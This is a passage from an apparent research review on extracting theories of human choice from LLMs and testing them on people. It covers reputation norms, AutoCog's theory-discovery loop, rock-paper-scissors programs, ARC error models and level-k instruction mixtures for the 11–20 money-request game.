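A custom that nobody has named would probably be harder for a model to state than a city. A city has a name, and an LLM's training text contains a great deal about it, so the model could give the answer once it had connected the evidence. A model trained on people's choices might also answer "fairness" because that is a common explanation of such choices in its training text, even if it uses a different rule to predict them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the stated rule with the model's own predictions in cases where fairness and other possible rules lead to different choices.

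## Whether theories extracted from a model describe people

A rule extracted from a model can match all of the model's predictions and still describe people badly, so checking how well it describes people requires data from people.

### Tabulating a model's judgements

The most direct way to get a rule is to put many cases to a model and tabulate its answers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) does this for norms of reputation. In each case, a donor either helps a receiver or refuses, and the LLM says whether the donor is "good" or "bad". The prompt also specifies whether the LLM previously thought the receiver good or bad. The researchers generated 43,200 prompts, varying the names, the wording and the kind of help, and gave them to 21 LLMs. Each model's norm consists of four rates, which measure how often it approves of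 helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person and refusing a bad person.

Theorists have names for some norms in which every number is 0 or 1.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | 75% |
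| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 24% |
| Stern-Judging | good | bad | bad | good | 96% |

The last column gives the share of encounters in which the donor helps, in a simulated population of 100 agents who tend to copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff. The recipient gains five times what the donor loses by helping, and all the agents agree on who is good.

Almost all the LLMs approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad people but differed on refusing them, which puts these models somewhere between Image Score and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. The answers also changed with the people's names, the kind of help, and an added instruction to maximise cooperation.

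These are rules in the full sense, since anyone can apply the four numbers to a new case. But the researchers chose the four categories in advance, from existing theory, so the table would not show it if a model's judgements also depended on whether the donor could afford to help. The models' norms also differ, so they cannot all accurately describe any one group of people. Pires and colleagues compared the norms with theory to find out what would happen if people adopted the models' judgements. Using them to describe the norms of human communities would require putting the same cases to people.

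### Finding an instruction that reproduces a behaviour

In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction. They started from a choice, such as giving away 30 of 100 dollars, and looked for a description of a person that leads an LLM to make that choice.

The researchers told GPT-4o to write each description without mentioning the game or implying the desired choice. They then had GPT-4o play the game ten times with that description. If its most common choice was not the intended one, they asked it to improve the description, up to three times. When the intended gift was 0 dollars, one description of a decision-maker who maximises their own benefit mostly produced gifts of 1 dollar. The revised version, about "an uncompromising negotiator", produced gifts of 0 dollars.

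Repeating this for the possible choices in seven roles from five economic games gave 10,696 descriptions. The researchers then weighted the descriptions so that GPT-4o's choices, taken together, matched those of 68,779 people, mostly college students. The words in the descriptions predicted the choices in sensible ways. "Generous" and "goodwill" went with larger gifts in the dictator game, and "risk" and "cautious" with smaller investments in a trust game. The 50 most important keywords accounted for 39 to 67 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's choices, depending on the game.

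This shows which motives make GPT-4o act in which ways. The researchers accept that "there is no guarantee" that the same motives produce the same behaviour in people. A close match to the human choices is weak evidence that they do, because the dictator game has only about a hundred possible whole-dollar gifts, and some mixture of the 1,892 descriptions will match almost any pattern of giving. As with the two instructions for dividing 20 dollars, a more informative test would be to fix the mixture in one game and use it to predict what the same people do in another.

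### A loop that writes programs and tests them

Several groups now have LLMs write short programs that reproduce people's choices. A program specifies what a generous person would do, whereas a description in words leaves the LLM to work that out. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that also designs and runs the experiments.

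In AutoCog's task, a participant sees two products that several experts have rated and chooses the better one. The screen shows how accurate each expert is, and participants don't learn after each choice whether they were right. Psychologists have three standard theories of such choices:

- *Take-The-Best*: go through the experts from most to least accurate, and follow the first one who rates the products differently.
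- *Tallying*: count how many experts prefer each product.
- *Weighted additive*, or WADD: multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy and add up the results.

AutoCog starts with two theories, each made up of a written description and a program, and then repeats a four-stage cycle. An LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is used for any reasoning a stage requires.

1. **Design.** For each theory, an LLM agent proposes an experiment in which that theory should beat the other, and a statistic that would show it. AutoCog simulates the experiment with both programs and normally accepts it only if 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart.
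2. **Data collection.** AutoCog runs the experiments, either on people it recruits online or on a model that stands in for them.
3. **Arbitration.** Both programs simulate the experiments so far. An LLM agent compares the results with the data, decides which theory is weaker and says what should change.
4. **Revision.** Another LLM agent rewrites the weaker theory's program, or replaces the whole theory. It tries several versions and keeps the one whose simulated results are closest to all the data so far.

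For each simulated participant, AutoCog draws the program's parameters at random from ranges specified in the theory, instead of fitting them to the data. A theory therefore cannot do well by having its parameters refitted to every new experiment.

### Recovering planted strategies

Gemini has read about the standard theories, so it could propose them regardless of the data. To test this, Jagadish and colleagues had AutoCog study simulated participants whose strategy they had chosen. They scored AutoCog's theory by the squared difference between the share of participants who picked product B and the share the theory predicted, averaged over all pairs of products. A perfect theory would score zero, and one that always predicted an even split would score 0.25 if the simulated participants were unanimous on every pair.

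When the planted strategy was a standard theory that was not among AutoCog's starting theories, those theories had an average error of 0.066. After five cycles, the two final theories averaged 0.013. The better of the two averaged 0.0025, close to the true strategy's error of 0.0006 on a repeat simulation. But the researchers picked the better theory by comparing both with the truth, which nobody can do with real people. When coin flips replaced three-quarters of the choices, the average error of the final theories rose to 0.029.

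AutoCog recovered choices better than it recovered the reasons for them. An LLM judge rated how similar the final theories' mechanisms were to the true ones, on a scale where 1 means the same decision rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 with the most noise.

The researchers also planted six strategies that psychologists would not usually propose for this task. AutoCog did well on alternating between the keys, repeating the same key and choosing at random, with errors of 0.003 to 0.014. Its error was 0.065 on a contrarian version of Take-The-Best. It found the exact mechanism behind each of these four strategies in at least two of three runs. It struggled with the other two, which relied on a single expert or went against the majority, with errors of 0.14 and 0.21. The researchers report that 20 cycles were enough to find theories that behaved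 much like these two. The data can therefore move AutoCog's theories away from Gemini's prior assumptions, though slowly when the strategy is strange enough.

The choice of experiments strongly affected what AutoCog found. With randomly generated experiments, it still found Take-The-Best in all three runs but never found the repeated key or the contrarian strategy. With experiments designed to separate two theories, it found the repeated key in all three runs and the contrarian strategy in two.

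### What the loop found with people

Jagadish and colleagues then ran AutoCog on people, for five cycles with two experiments each and 25 new participants per experiment. In the first run, every rating was 0 or 1. The winning theory was a version of WADD in which people raise each expert's accuracy to some power and use the result as a weight. Changing the power can make the theory act like Tallying, WADD or Take-The-Best. Suppose an expert who is 90 per cent accurate prefers product A, and experts with accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 per cent prefer B. With a power of 0, all experts count equally and B wins by three to one, as in Tallying. With a power of 1, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9, as in WADD. With a power of 10, A wins by 0.35 to 0.14, as in Take-The-Best. On data from an older study by other researchers, the winning theory's error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for WADD and nearly 0.08 for Tallying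 and Take-The-Best.

In the second run, experts could give ratings on a longer scale, such as 0 to 5. AutoCog started from Take-The-Best and Tallying and dropped both within two cycles. In one of its two final theories, Diminishing Returns WADD, a one-point difference counts for more between low ratings than between high ones. In the other, Satisficing WADD, people consider only whether a rating is good enough. Both theories had an error of 0.018, but the researchers chose Diminishing Returns WADD because more than half of Satisficing WADD's predictions were close to an even split.

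They registered three predictions in advance and tested them on 150 new people.

- **Against rival theories.** On choices where Diminishing Returns WADD and ordinary WADD disagree, about 63 per cent of answers followed the new theory. The figures against Take-The-Best and Tallying were 63 and 68 per cent.
- **Low against high ratings.** One product had ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and the other 0, 5, 2 and 2. Ordinary WADD treats the two one-point differences alike, apart from the experts' accuracy. On choices like this, people picked the product with the advantage at the low end 58 per cent of the time.
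- **Shifting all the ratings up.** Adding the same amount to every rating should make people's preferences weaker. The predicted option's share fell from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent. This passed the one-sided test that the researchers had planned, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 6.1 points, so the evidence is weak.

The second result is the cleanest evidence for diminishing sensitivity, though the effect is modest. As the researchers point out, prospect theory already applies much the same idea to money. AutoCog proposed it for expert ratings, where none of the standard theories includes it, and its prediction held for new people.

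*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a similar system elsewhere in psychology. The researchers applied the system to three tasks: judging which series of coin flips looks more random, working out which object a speaker means, and guessing which numbers belong together. In each task, the system found theories that predicted people's behaviour better than leading theories from the literature. It also recovered "alien" theories that the researchers had planted, such as one on which a series looks more random the more heads it contains. But its best theory of coin flips has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, whereas the most complex theory it started from has seven in total. When the researchers removed parts of the discovered theories, they found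 that much of the complexity was needed. If so, a fully explicit rule can still be too complicated for anyone to apply without a computer.

### Theories found without people

Both systems used human data to find their theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AutoCog could find theories without it. The researchers ran AutoCog for 25 cycles on the behavioural foundation model Centaur, which answered all fifty experiments in place of people. The task was the one with longer rating scales, and the starting theories were again Take-The-Best and Tallying. The researchers tested the two final theories on people only after the run, using the ten experiments from AutoCog's second human run.

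| Theory | Origin | Error on the ten human experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing Returns WADD | Found with people, in these ten experiments | 0.018 |
| Satisficing WADD | Found with people, in these ten experiments | 0.018 |
| Relative contextual salience lexicographic (RCSL) | Found on Centaur | 0.021 |
| Contextual relative advantage normalization (CRAN) | Found on Centaur | 0.034 |
| Take-The-Best | Starting theory | 0.110 |
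| Tallying | Starting theory | 0.161 |

An error of 0.021 means that the theory's prediction of the share of people choosing a product is typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for Take-The-Best. RCSL did almost as well as the theories AutoCog had developed with people, even though AutoCog had used the test experiments to develop them. This is direct evidence that a rule extracted from a model can describe people whose choices the model was never given.

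In both new theories, CRAN and RCSL, how much a difference between two products matters depends on the largest difference between them. In CRAN, a large difference makes smaller ones matter less. RCSL combines Take-The-Best's search through the experts with WADD's weighted sum.

Suppose three experts are 90, 75 and 60 per cent accurate. They give product A ratings of 4, 1 and 2, and product B ratings of 3, 5 and 3. A person considers the experts in order of accuracy and may stop at any of them. The chance of stopping at an expert depends on *r*, the gap between that expert's two ratings divided by the largest such gap, which here is 4. The theory's formula for this chance is λ*r*^α / (*r*^α + θ^α). With λ, α and θ all set to 1, this becomes *r* / (*r* + 1).

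| Expert | Prefers | *r* | Chance of stopping, if reached | Overall chance of stopping here | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 75% accurate | B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 60% accurate | B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| No stop | B, by the weighted sum | | | 0.32 | −0.10 |

In the last row, dividing the accuracies by their total gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Multiplying these by the relative differences gives 0.40 × 0.25 − 0.33 × 1 − 0.27 × 0.25 = −0.30, and the person gets this far 32 per cent of the time. The evidence adds up to −0.38 for A and, by symmetry, +0.38 for B. A standard formula converts the gap between these totals into a probability. If the person is moderately sensitive to the evidence (β = 2) and chooses at random one time in ten, the theory predicts a 79 per cent chance of choosing B.

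If the most accurate expert instead sees the large difference, A's ratings are 5, 2 and 2 and B's are 1, 3 and 3. The same calculation then gives A a probability of 80 per cent. Take-The-Best picks A in both cases because it ignores the size of the most accurate expert's preference, which was small in the first case. Tallying picks B in both cases because two of the three experts prefer it.

### How much the Centaur result supports

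Ordinary WADD agrees with RCSL in both of these examples, but the researchers left it out of their comparison. They compared their new theories with Take-The-Best, Tallying and the two refined versions of WADD from the human run. Take-The-Best and Tallying are weak baselines here because both ignore the size of a difference, and both were discarded almost at once in the human run. If λ is 0, RCSL never stops early and becomes a weighted sum of the differences, scaled by the largest. Without a score for ordinary WADD on the ten experiments, one can't tell how much of RCSL's success comes from its new parts.

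Jagadish and colleagues have a good explanation of why the method could work despite Centaur's known failures. AutoCog uses Centaur's answers only to decide which of two theories is closer and whether a revision is an improvement. Suppose 70 per cent of people would choose B, Centaur chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and two theories predict 20 and 75 per cent. Centaur's rate is 20 points too high, but the second theory is still closer to both Centaur and people. If the theories predict 75 and 85 per cent instead, the first is closer to people but the second is closer to Centaur, so AutoCog would pick the wrong one. The researchers therefore suggest using a model in the early cycles, when the theories differ widely, and switching to people as the theories converge.

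The task also suited Centaur. Its training data included the version with ratings of 0 and 1, so the new experiments were close to what it had been trained on. Participants get no feedback and each choice is independent, so Centaur's failure to adapt when circumstances change could not make its predictions worse here, though it could in a trust game, where each player responds to the other.

This was a single run, and Gemini wrote the theories. Gemini's training covered the psychology of choice well, so it might have produced something like RCSL even from rather poor data. The tests with planted strategies show that AutoCog does respond to data, but running the loop on an LLM without Centaur's training would show how much Centaur's answers contributed. Human data were also needed to show that RCSL describes people better than CRAN.

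### When people and models follow different programs

A rule can fit a model very well and still be wrong about people, as an experiment with repeated rock-paper-scissors shows. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used records of 411 people who had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents, each with a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers had four LLMs play under the same conditions, with instructions based on those the people had received.

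They then searched for programs that predict each player's next move, using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the better ones. They scored programs on accuracy and on how easy the code is to understand, and for each kind of player chose the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best. The programs for human players predicted moves about as well as a neural network and much better than an established game theory model.

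All the selected programs learn which moves have worked well and try to predict the opponent, but they differ in how they predict. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash count how often one move follows another, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table.

Suppose an opponent usually plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and starts again. Each move comes up a third of the time, so counting moves doesn't help predict the next one, but a table of which move follows which soon shows that paper comes after rock. The program for people also tracks which of its own moves worked after each combination of previous moves, so it can still learn to win, but more slowly because there are nine combinations to learn about. This fits the results, in which the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 reached a high win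 rate sooner than people did, though people ended up at a similar level.

The programs did not transfer well between people and LLMs. Even with refitted parameters, the program for people predicted each LLM less accurately than that LLM's own program did. The LLMs' programs also predicted people less accurately than the program for people did. But the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's players almost as well as their own.

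These LLMs played as themselves, without training on human choices, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Centaur. It does show the risk of extracting a rule from an ordinary LLM without testing it on people. Gemini's program looks like a good psychological theory and is built from ideas that researchers already use for humans, but a reader couldn't tell from the code that people keep a simpler record of their opponents. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, supported by the accuracy of the programs' predictions.

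### Explaining single answers

All these programs describe the average behaviour of a group. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule behind each individual mistake on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

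For each wrong answer, the researchers gave an LLM a program for the correct rule and asked it to change a few lines so that the program produced that answer instead. They ran every altered program and kept those that reproduced the answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. After excluding trivial errors and likely slips of the mouse, they found such a program for 49 per cent of people's remaining wrong attempts.

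In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21 per cent of the errors the method could reproduce came from rules like this one, which fitted only some of the examples. Another 2 per cent or so came from rules that fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one, so these rules are arguably just as valid. People's rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs.

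Two LLMs trained to reason at length, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, made the same broad kinds of error as people but tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with a model's at 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A classifier that saw only how an incorrect program differed from the correct one could partly tell human errors from machine errors, though not reliably for the models that were more accurate than people. A model and a person can share a general habit, such as settling for a rule that fits most of the evidence, but apply it in different cases, so a theory extracted from the model may describe the habit without predicting a particular person's decision.

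A matching program also gives limited evidence about a single person. The researchers found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer. When they planted errors with known programs, their method reproduced nearly all the answers but recovered the exact program in only about two-thirds of cases. They also selected each program because it reproduced an answer somebody had already given. The person who turned the rightmost shape red may have chosen it for its position or for some other reason.

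## Whether predictions hold when the rules of a game change

A rule that describes people well in one experiment may stop working when the experiment changes. In the two studies that test this most directly, the researchers fixed how they would describe people to an LLM before comparing its predictions with what people did under the game's new rules. Manning and Horton used instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning, and Na and colleagues used short profiles based on records of earlier behaviour.

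### The 11–20 game

Manning and Horton started from a game that the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. If Dana asks for 18 and Noam for 19, Dana gets 38 shekels and Noam gets 19.

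The game shows roughly how many steps ahead people think. In the theory of *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20, the largest safe amount. A level-1 player expects the opponent to ask for 20, so asks for 19 and hopes to collect 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on down to 11.

Standard game theory predicts an *equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, players have to randomise. If 5 per cent of opponents ask for 20, then asking for 19 earns 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20 shekels on average, the same as asking for 20. The other equilibrium percentages make every request from 15 to 18 also worth 20 shekels on average.

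| Request | Level | Equilibrium | 108 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants with other students. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. This doesn't change the equilibrium, but 47 per cent of students asked for 19, compared with 12 per cent in the basic game. In the "costless" version, any request below 20 pays 17 shekels plus the possible bonus, so undercutting by several steps costs no more than undercutting by one. In this version, 40 per cent asked for 19.

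### Fitting a mixture of instructions

With no special instruction, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of 1,000 plays of the basic game. That is a sensible request, but people's requests vary far more. Manning and Horton therefore wrote ten instructions, most of them describing a range of reasoning levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". GPT-4o played the game 100 times under each one. They then looked for the mixture of instructions whose requests, taken together, came closest to the students'. In symbols, they chose the weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ that minimise

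*d*(*P*, *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*P*₁₀)

Here *P* is the distribution of the students' requests, *P*₁ to *P*₁₀ are the distributions that GPT-4o produced under the ten instructions, and *d* is a measure of distance between distributions. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If one instruction always led to a request of 20 and another led equally often to 17 and 18, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give a mixture in which 10 per cent of requests were 20, 45 per cent were 17 and 45 per cent were 18.

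The best mixture put 47 per cent of the weight on the instruction quoted above, 34 per cent on one covering levels 0 to 5, and 11 per cent on an instruction to pick at random among the lower numbers. It reduced the KL divergence between the model's choices and the students' from 2.7 to 0.3. Manning and Horton then applied the mixture to the two variants without refitting it. In the costless game, the divergence was 0.15, compared with 0.93 for the model without instructions. In the cycle game, it was 0.28, compared with 0.95.

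They also fitted three sets of instructions that had nothing to do with strategic reasoning, and these failed in two different ways. Telling GPT-4o to be one of 20 historical figures hardly changed what it did. The best mixture was 89 per cent Julius Caesar and 11 per cent Confucius, and its divergence was still 2.16. The 16 Myers-Briggs personality types did no better, with a divergence of 2.36. GPT-4o mostly asked for 19 under every instruction in these two sets, so changing the weights could not make its choices much more varied. Both sets therefore failed on the game used for fitting, and compared with the plain model they did even worse on the variants.

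The third set consisted of ten instructions of the form "always pick 17", one for each number. These fitted the basic game perfectly, because each instruction could be weighted by the percentage of students who picked its number. They predicted the same percentages for the variants, and did worse there than GPT-4o with no instruction. As with "choose a number between 6 and 9" in the dictator game, a perfect fit to one game was no evidence that the instructions would predict another.

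### Four new games

The variants were already in print, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them. Manning and Horton next wrote four games of their own. Three were versions of the basic, cycle and costless games with numbers from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 10 points, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. They registered the instructions and weights in advance and ran all the simulations before collecting choices from 955 people recruited online.

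The level-k mixture's divergence from people's choices was 53 to 73 per cent smaller than the plain model's, depending on the game. By Wasserstein distance, however, the plain model did slightly better in the costless game. Each of the three unrelated sets failed to beat the plain model in at least two of the four games.

In the basic and cycle games, the mixture also predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding 11–20 game did. In the basic game, the new participants most often chose 8, which corresponds to 18 in the 11–20 game, whereas the students had most often chosen 17. A fixed population of level-k players would make corresponding choices in both versions, with level 0 choosing the top number, level 1 the number below it, and so on.

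One possible reason is that the new bonus is half as large while a player still gives up one point for each step down, so undercutting a long way gains less. The participants were also not students. GPT-4o may have adjusted for the smaller bonus when applying the instructions, which a table of levels cannot do, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why it predicted better.

### 1,500 games drawn at random

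Four games chosen by the researchers could happen to suit the method, so Manning and Horton also tested it on the 1,500 games they had drawn at random from their space of 883,320. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 of the 4,500 people recruited, covering 1,490 games. They had fixed the instructions and weights months before, using only the 108 students' choices in the basic game.

Some of these games are very different from the original. In one, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that number minus two, and both receive 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. A level-0 player picks 14, which guarantees 12 points. A level-1 player who expects this picks 8, for 6 points plus the bonus. A level-2 player who expects 8 picks 14 and receives 22. Successive levels therefore alternate between 14 and 8, whereas in the original game each level picks one less than the level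 below it.

Manning and Horton scored each prediction by the probability it gave to what people chose. GPT-4o played each game only 100 times, so some numbers that people chose would have had a probability of zero. To avoid this, the researchers assumed that players follow the prediction 80 per cent of the time and choose at random otherwise. The level-k mixture typically gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that the plain model gave them. If the plain model gave a choice a probability of 10 per cent, the mixture would typically give it about 15 per cent.

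Manning and Horton also compared the mixture with two theories. The first was the equilibrium, which they selected by a standard procedure when a game had several, and the mixture's advantage was 1.38. The second was the *cognitive hierarchy model*, a relative of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players choose at random and everybody else responds to the mix of players at lower levels. They set the average level at 1.5, a value from earlier research, and the mixture's advantage was 1.48. They added this comparison after registering their plans. The theory might have done better with an average level fitted to these games, but that would have required data from those games.

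These ratios depend on how much random play one assumes. Each entry in the table is the mixture's typical probability divided by its rival's. The cognitive hierarchy model already includes random play, so the researchers added none to it.

| Random play assumed | Plain GPT-4o | Equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy | All numbers equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.52 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
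| 10% | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.24 |

The mixture is ahead throughout, but the last column makes this less impressive. With 20 per cent random play, its advantage over a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely, is only 1.22. Its advantage over each of the three serious rivals is larger, so all three did worse than the uniform guess.

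The predictions may still have contained information. Suppose a game offers ten numbers and the equilibrium is to pick one of them. If the prediction assumes 20 per cent random play, it gives that number a probability of 82 per cent and every other number 2 per cent. If 30 per cent of people pick the predicted number, the prediction is right three times as often as chance. But the score heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the prediction does worse than a uniform guess. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to people's choices is about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the uniform guess.

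A simpler measure, how often people chose a model's most likely number, gives a different ranking. The equilibrium was right 30.4 per cent of the time, the cognitive hierarchy model 28.5 per cent, the level-k mixture 24.3 per cent and plain GPT-4o 16.8 per cent. Picking at random would be right about 9 per cent of the time. For predicting a single choice in a new game of this kind, the equilibrium or the cognitive hierarchy model would do better than the mixture. The mixture's strength was in predicting how widely people's choices would spread. In 86 per cent of games, everybody chose a number that GPT-4o had picked at least once in its 100 plays.

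It is also unclear how much of the gain came from level-k reasoning. The mixture uses several instructions, so its play is more varied than that of one model without instructions, and this variety improves the score whether or not it comes from the right theory. Manning and Horton could rule out some alternatives in the four smaller games because they also tested the historical figures and personality types there, but they did not test those on the 1,500 games.

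### What the random draw guarantees

For each game, Manning and Horton took the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave each person's choice, subtracted the rival's, and averaged the differences over the players. They then averaged the results over all the games. Because they drew the games at random, this average is an unbiased estimate of the average over the population of games, and its margin of error depends mainly on how many games they drew. Three people per game are too few to estimate the difference precisely for any one game but enough for the overall average. For the comparison with plain GPT-4o, the average's 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.48 to 1.59.

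The estimate holds whether or not level-k reasoning is correct. If GPT-4o had read about a few of the games, this would have little effect on the estimate, because those games count only in proportion to their share of the population.

However, comparing two predictors' average performance doesn't show whether either is accurate enough to be useful, or how well they predict play in a particular kind of game. The mixture was not significantly worse than a rival under any of the 11 rules for winning the bonus, but under four of them it was not significantly better than a uniform guess. The estimate is also specific to the kind of people who took part and to the population of games as the researchers sampled it. A mistake in removing duplicates made some kinds of game more likely to be drawn than the researchers intended, though the results varied little between kinds.

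The most important limit is the population of games. All 883,320 have two players who choose a number once and never meet again. The guarantee does not cover games outside this population, such as those with three players or those in which people can talk or take revenge. Drawing more games from the population would not change this.

### What an instruction has to contain

Manning and Horton use instructions to an LLM to apply a theory to games that its formulas don't cover. They could not use the standard level-k model as a benchmark for the 1,500 games because no mechanical rule defines what a level-0 player does in all of them. If both players win a large bonus for choosing the lowest number, for example, the obvious choice may be the lowest number instead of the highest. GPT-4o can infer from a game's rules what "0-level" means in that game. However, nobody can work out the prediction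 from the instruction alone, and another LLM may interpret the instruction differently. Manning and Horton ran all their simulations on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) examines how much the instruction has to spell out. It simulates an experiment in which four people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Buyers pay a dollar for each period they wait, and the wait grows by one period with every earlier purchase. In the first condition, nobody knows what the product is worth. In the second, about half the people know, so a queue suggests that the product is good and an empty queue suggests that it is bad. Human participants who don't know the product's worth buy less often in the second condition when there is no queue,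 and a longer wait puts them off less than in the first.

GPT-4o showed neither effect when given only the ordinary participant instructions. It calculated that the product was worth $1.75 on average, so it bought when the wait cost $1 and refused when it cost $2 or more, whether or not others were informed. When the researchers also explained both conditions of the experiment, it bought less often at an empty queue, as people did, but still never bought after a longer wait. It showed both human effects only when the researchers also told it to start with a belief about what it could not observe and update that belief based on what the visible cue suggested.

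Kong and colleagues report the same pattern in a crowdfunding game and with three other models, but a simple task about product demand needed only the explanation of the design. They note that models with stronger reasoning need less instruction on how to think, but still need a proper description of the situation.

The added sentence about beliefs is a short theory of how people behave in this experiment, and the researchers knew from the published results that people draw inferences from queues. In a new situation, someone would have to decide whether people will notice such a cue, and an LLM told to look for one might find it even where people would miss it. Kong and colleagues consider Manning and Horton's approach effective but specific to its task, and their own approach seems open to much the same criticism.

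### Profiles drawn from earlier behaviour

Na and colleagues relied more on data to choose what goes into the description. In each of three families of games, they tested their profiles on different people playing under different designs.

| Family | Used to build and select profiles | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: groups repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pool | 366 games, each with its own design | 250 games with 40 new designs |
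| Bargaining: three people trade chips whose values differ from person to person | 96 games with two or three types of chip | 48 games with four types |
| Money requests: the games that Manning and Horton drew | 1,670 choices in 596 games | 2,502 choices in 884 other games |

The researchers began with features that earlier studies suggested might matter (30 for public goods, 20 for bargaining and 7 for money requests). An LLM read the record of each person's behaviour and scored the person from 0 to 10 on each feature, citing the evidence. If the record contained no direct evidence for a feature, the LLM gave no score. One participant in a money-request game could choose from 1 to 6 and chose 6, which guaranteed the highest payoff. The LLM gave the participant 9 for sensitivity to payoffs, but no score for depth of strategic reasoning, because players at several levels of reasoning could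 have made the same choice.

Another LLM then simulated games, giving each player one of these profiles. To find out which features helped, the researchers reran the simulations with only one feature visible at a time and compared the results with what people had done. They kept the best feature and tried adding each of the others to it, accepting an addition only if it reduced the error both overall and in every planned comparison. In all three families, one additional feature met this standard, but no third feature did.

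For the test on new designs, they converted the Wasserstein distance *D* between simulated and human outcomes to the 0-to-100 scale described earlier:

100 × (*D*guess − *D*) / (*D*guess − *D*human)

*D*guess is the distance for an uninformed guess, and *D*human is the typical distance between two samples of people. In public goods games, these are 0.258 and 0.091. The outcome is a group's earnings, scaled so that 0 means nobody paid in and 1 means everybody paid in everything. The best single feature gave a distance of 0.149, so its score is 100 × (0.258 − 0.149) / (0.258 − 0.091), or about 65. A simulation that does worse than the guess gets a negative score.

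### One feature was enough

| Family | Best single feature | No profile | One feature | Two features | All features | Best general persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying in less after others behave badly | −1.0 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 18.6 |
| Bargaining | Proposing trades of many chips at once | 40.5 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| Money requests | Sensitivity to payoffs | 12.2 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

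The last column gives the best of three ready-made collections of personas, which describe people's backgrounds or survey answers. One well-chosen feature did better than any of these collections, and much better than no profile. Adding more information gave no clear benefit, and in bargaining, showing every feature was clearly worse than showing one. The other differences between profile sizes were too small to be sure of.

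Whether predictions hold may depend on how different the new games are. When Na and colleagues divided the bargaining groups so that both halves of the data included two, three and four types of chip, predictions scored 81.0 with the full profile, 67.8 with the best single feature and 52.5 with no profile. One would expect this if most of the features describe how people behave in particular game designs and only a few describe something that carries over to others, though the number of games was small.

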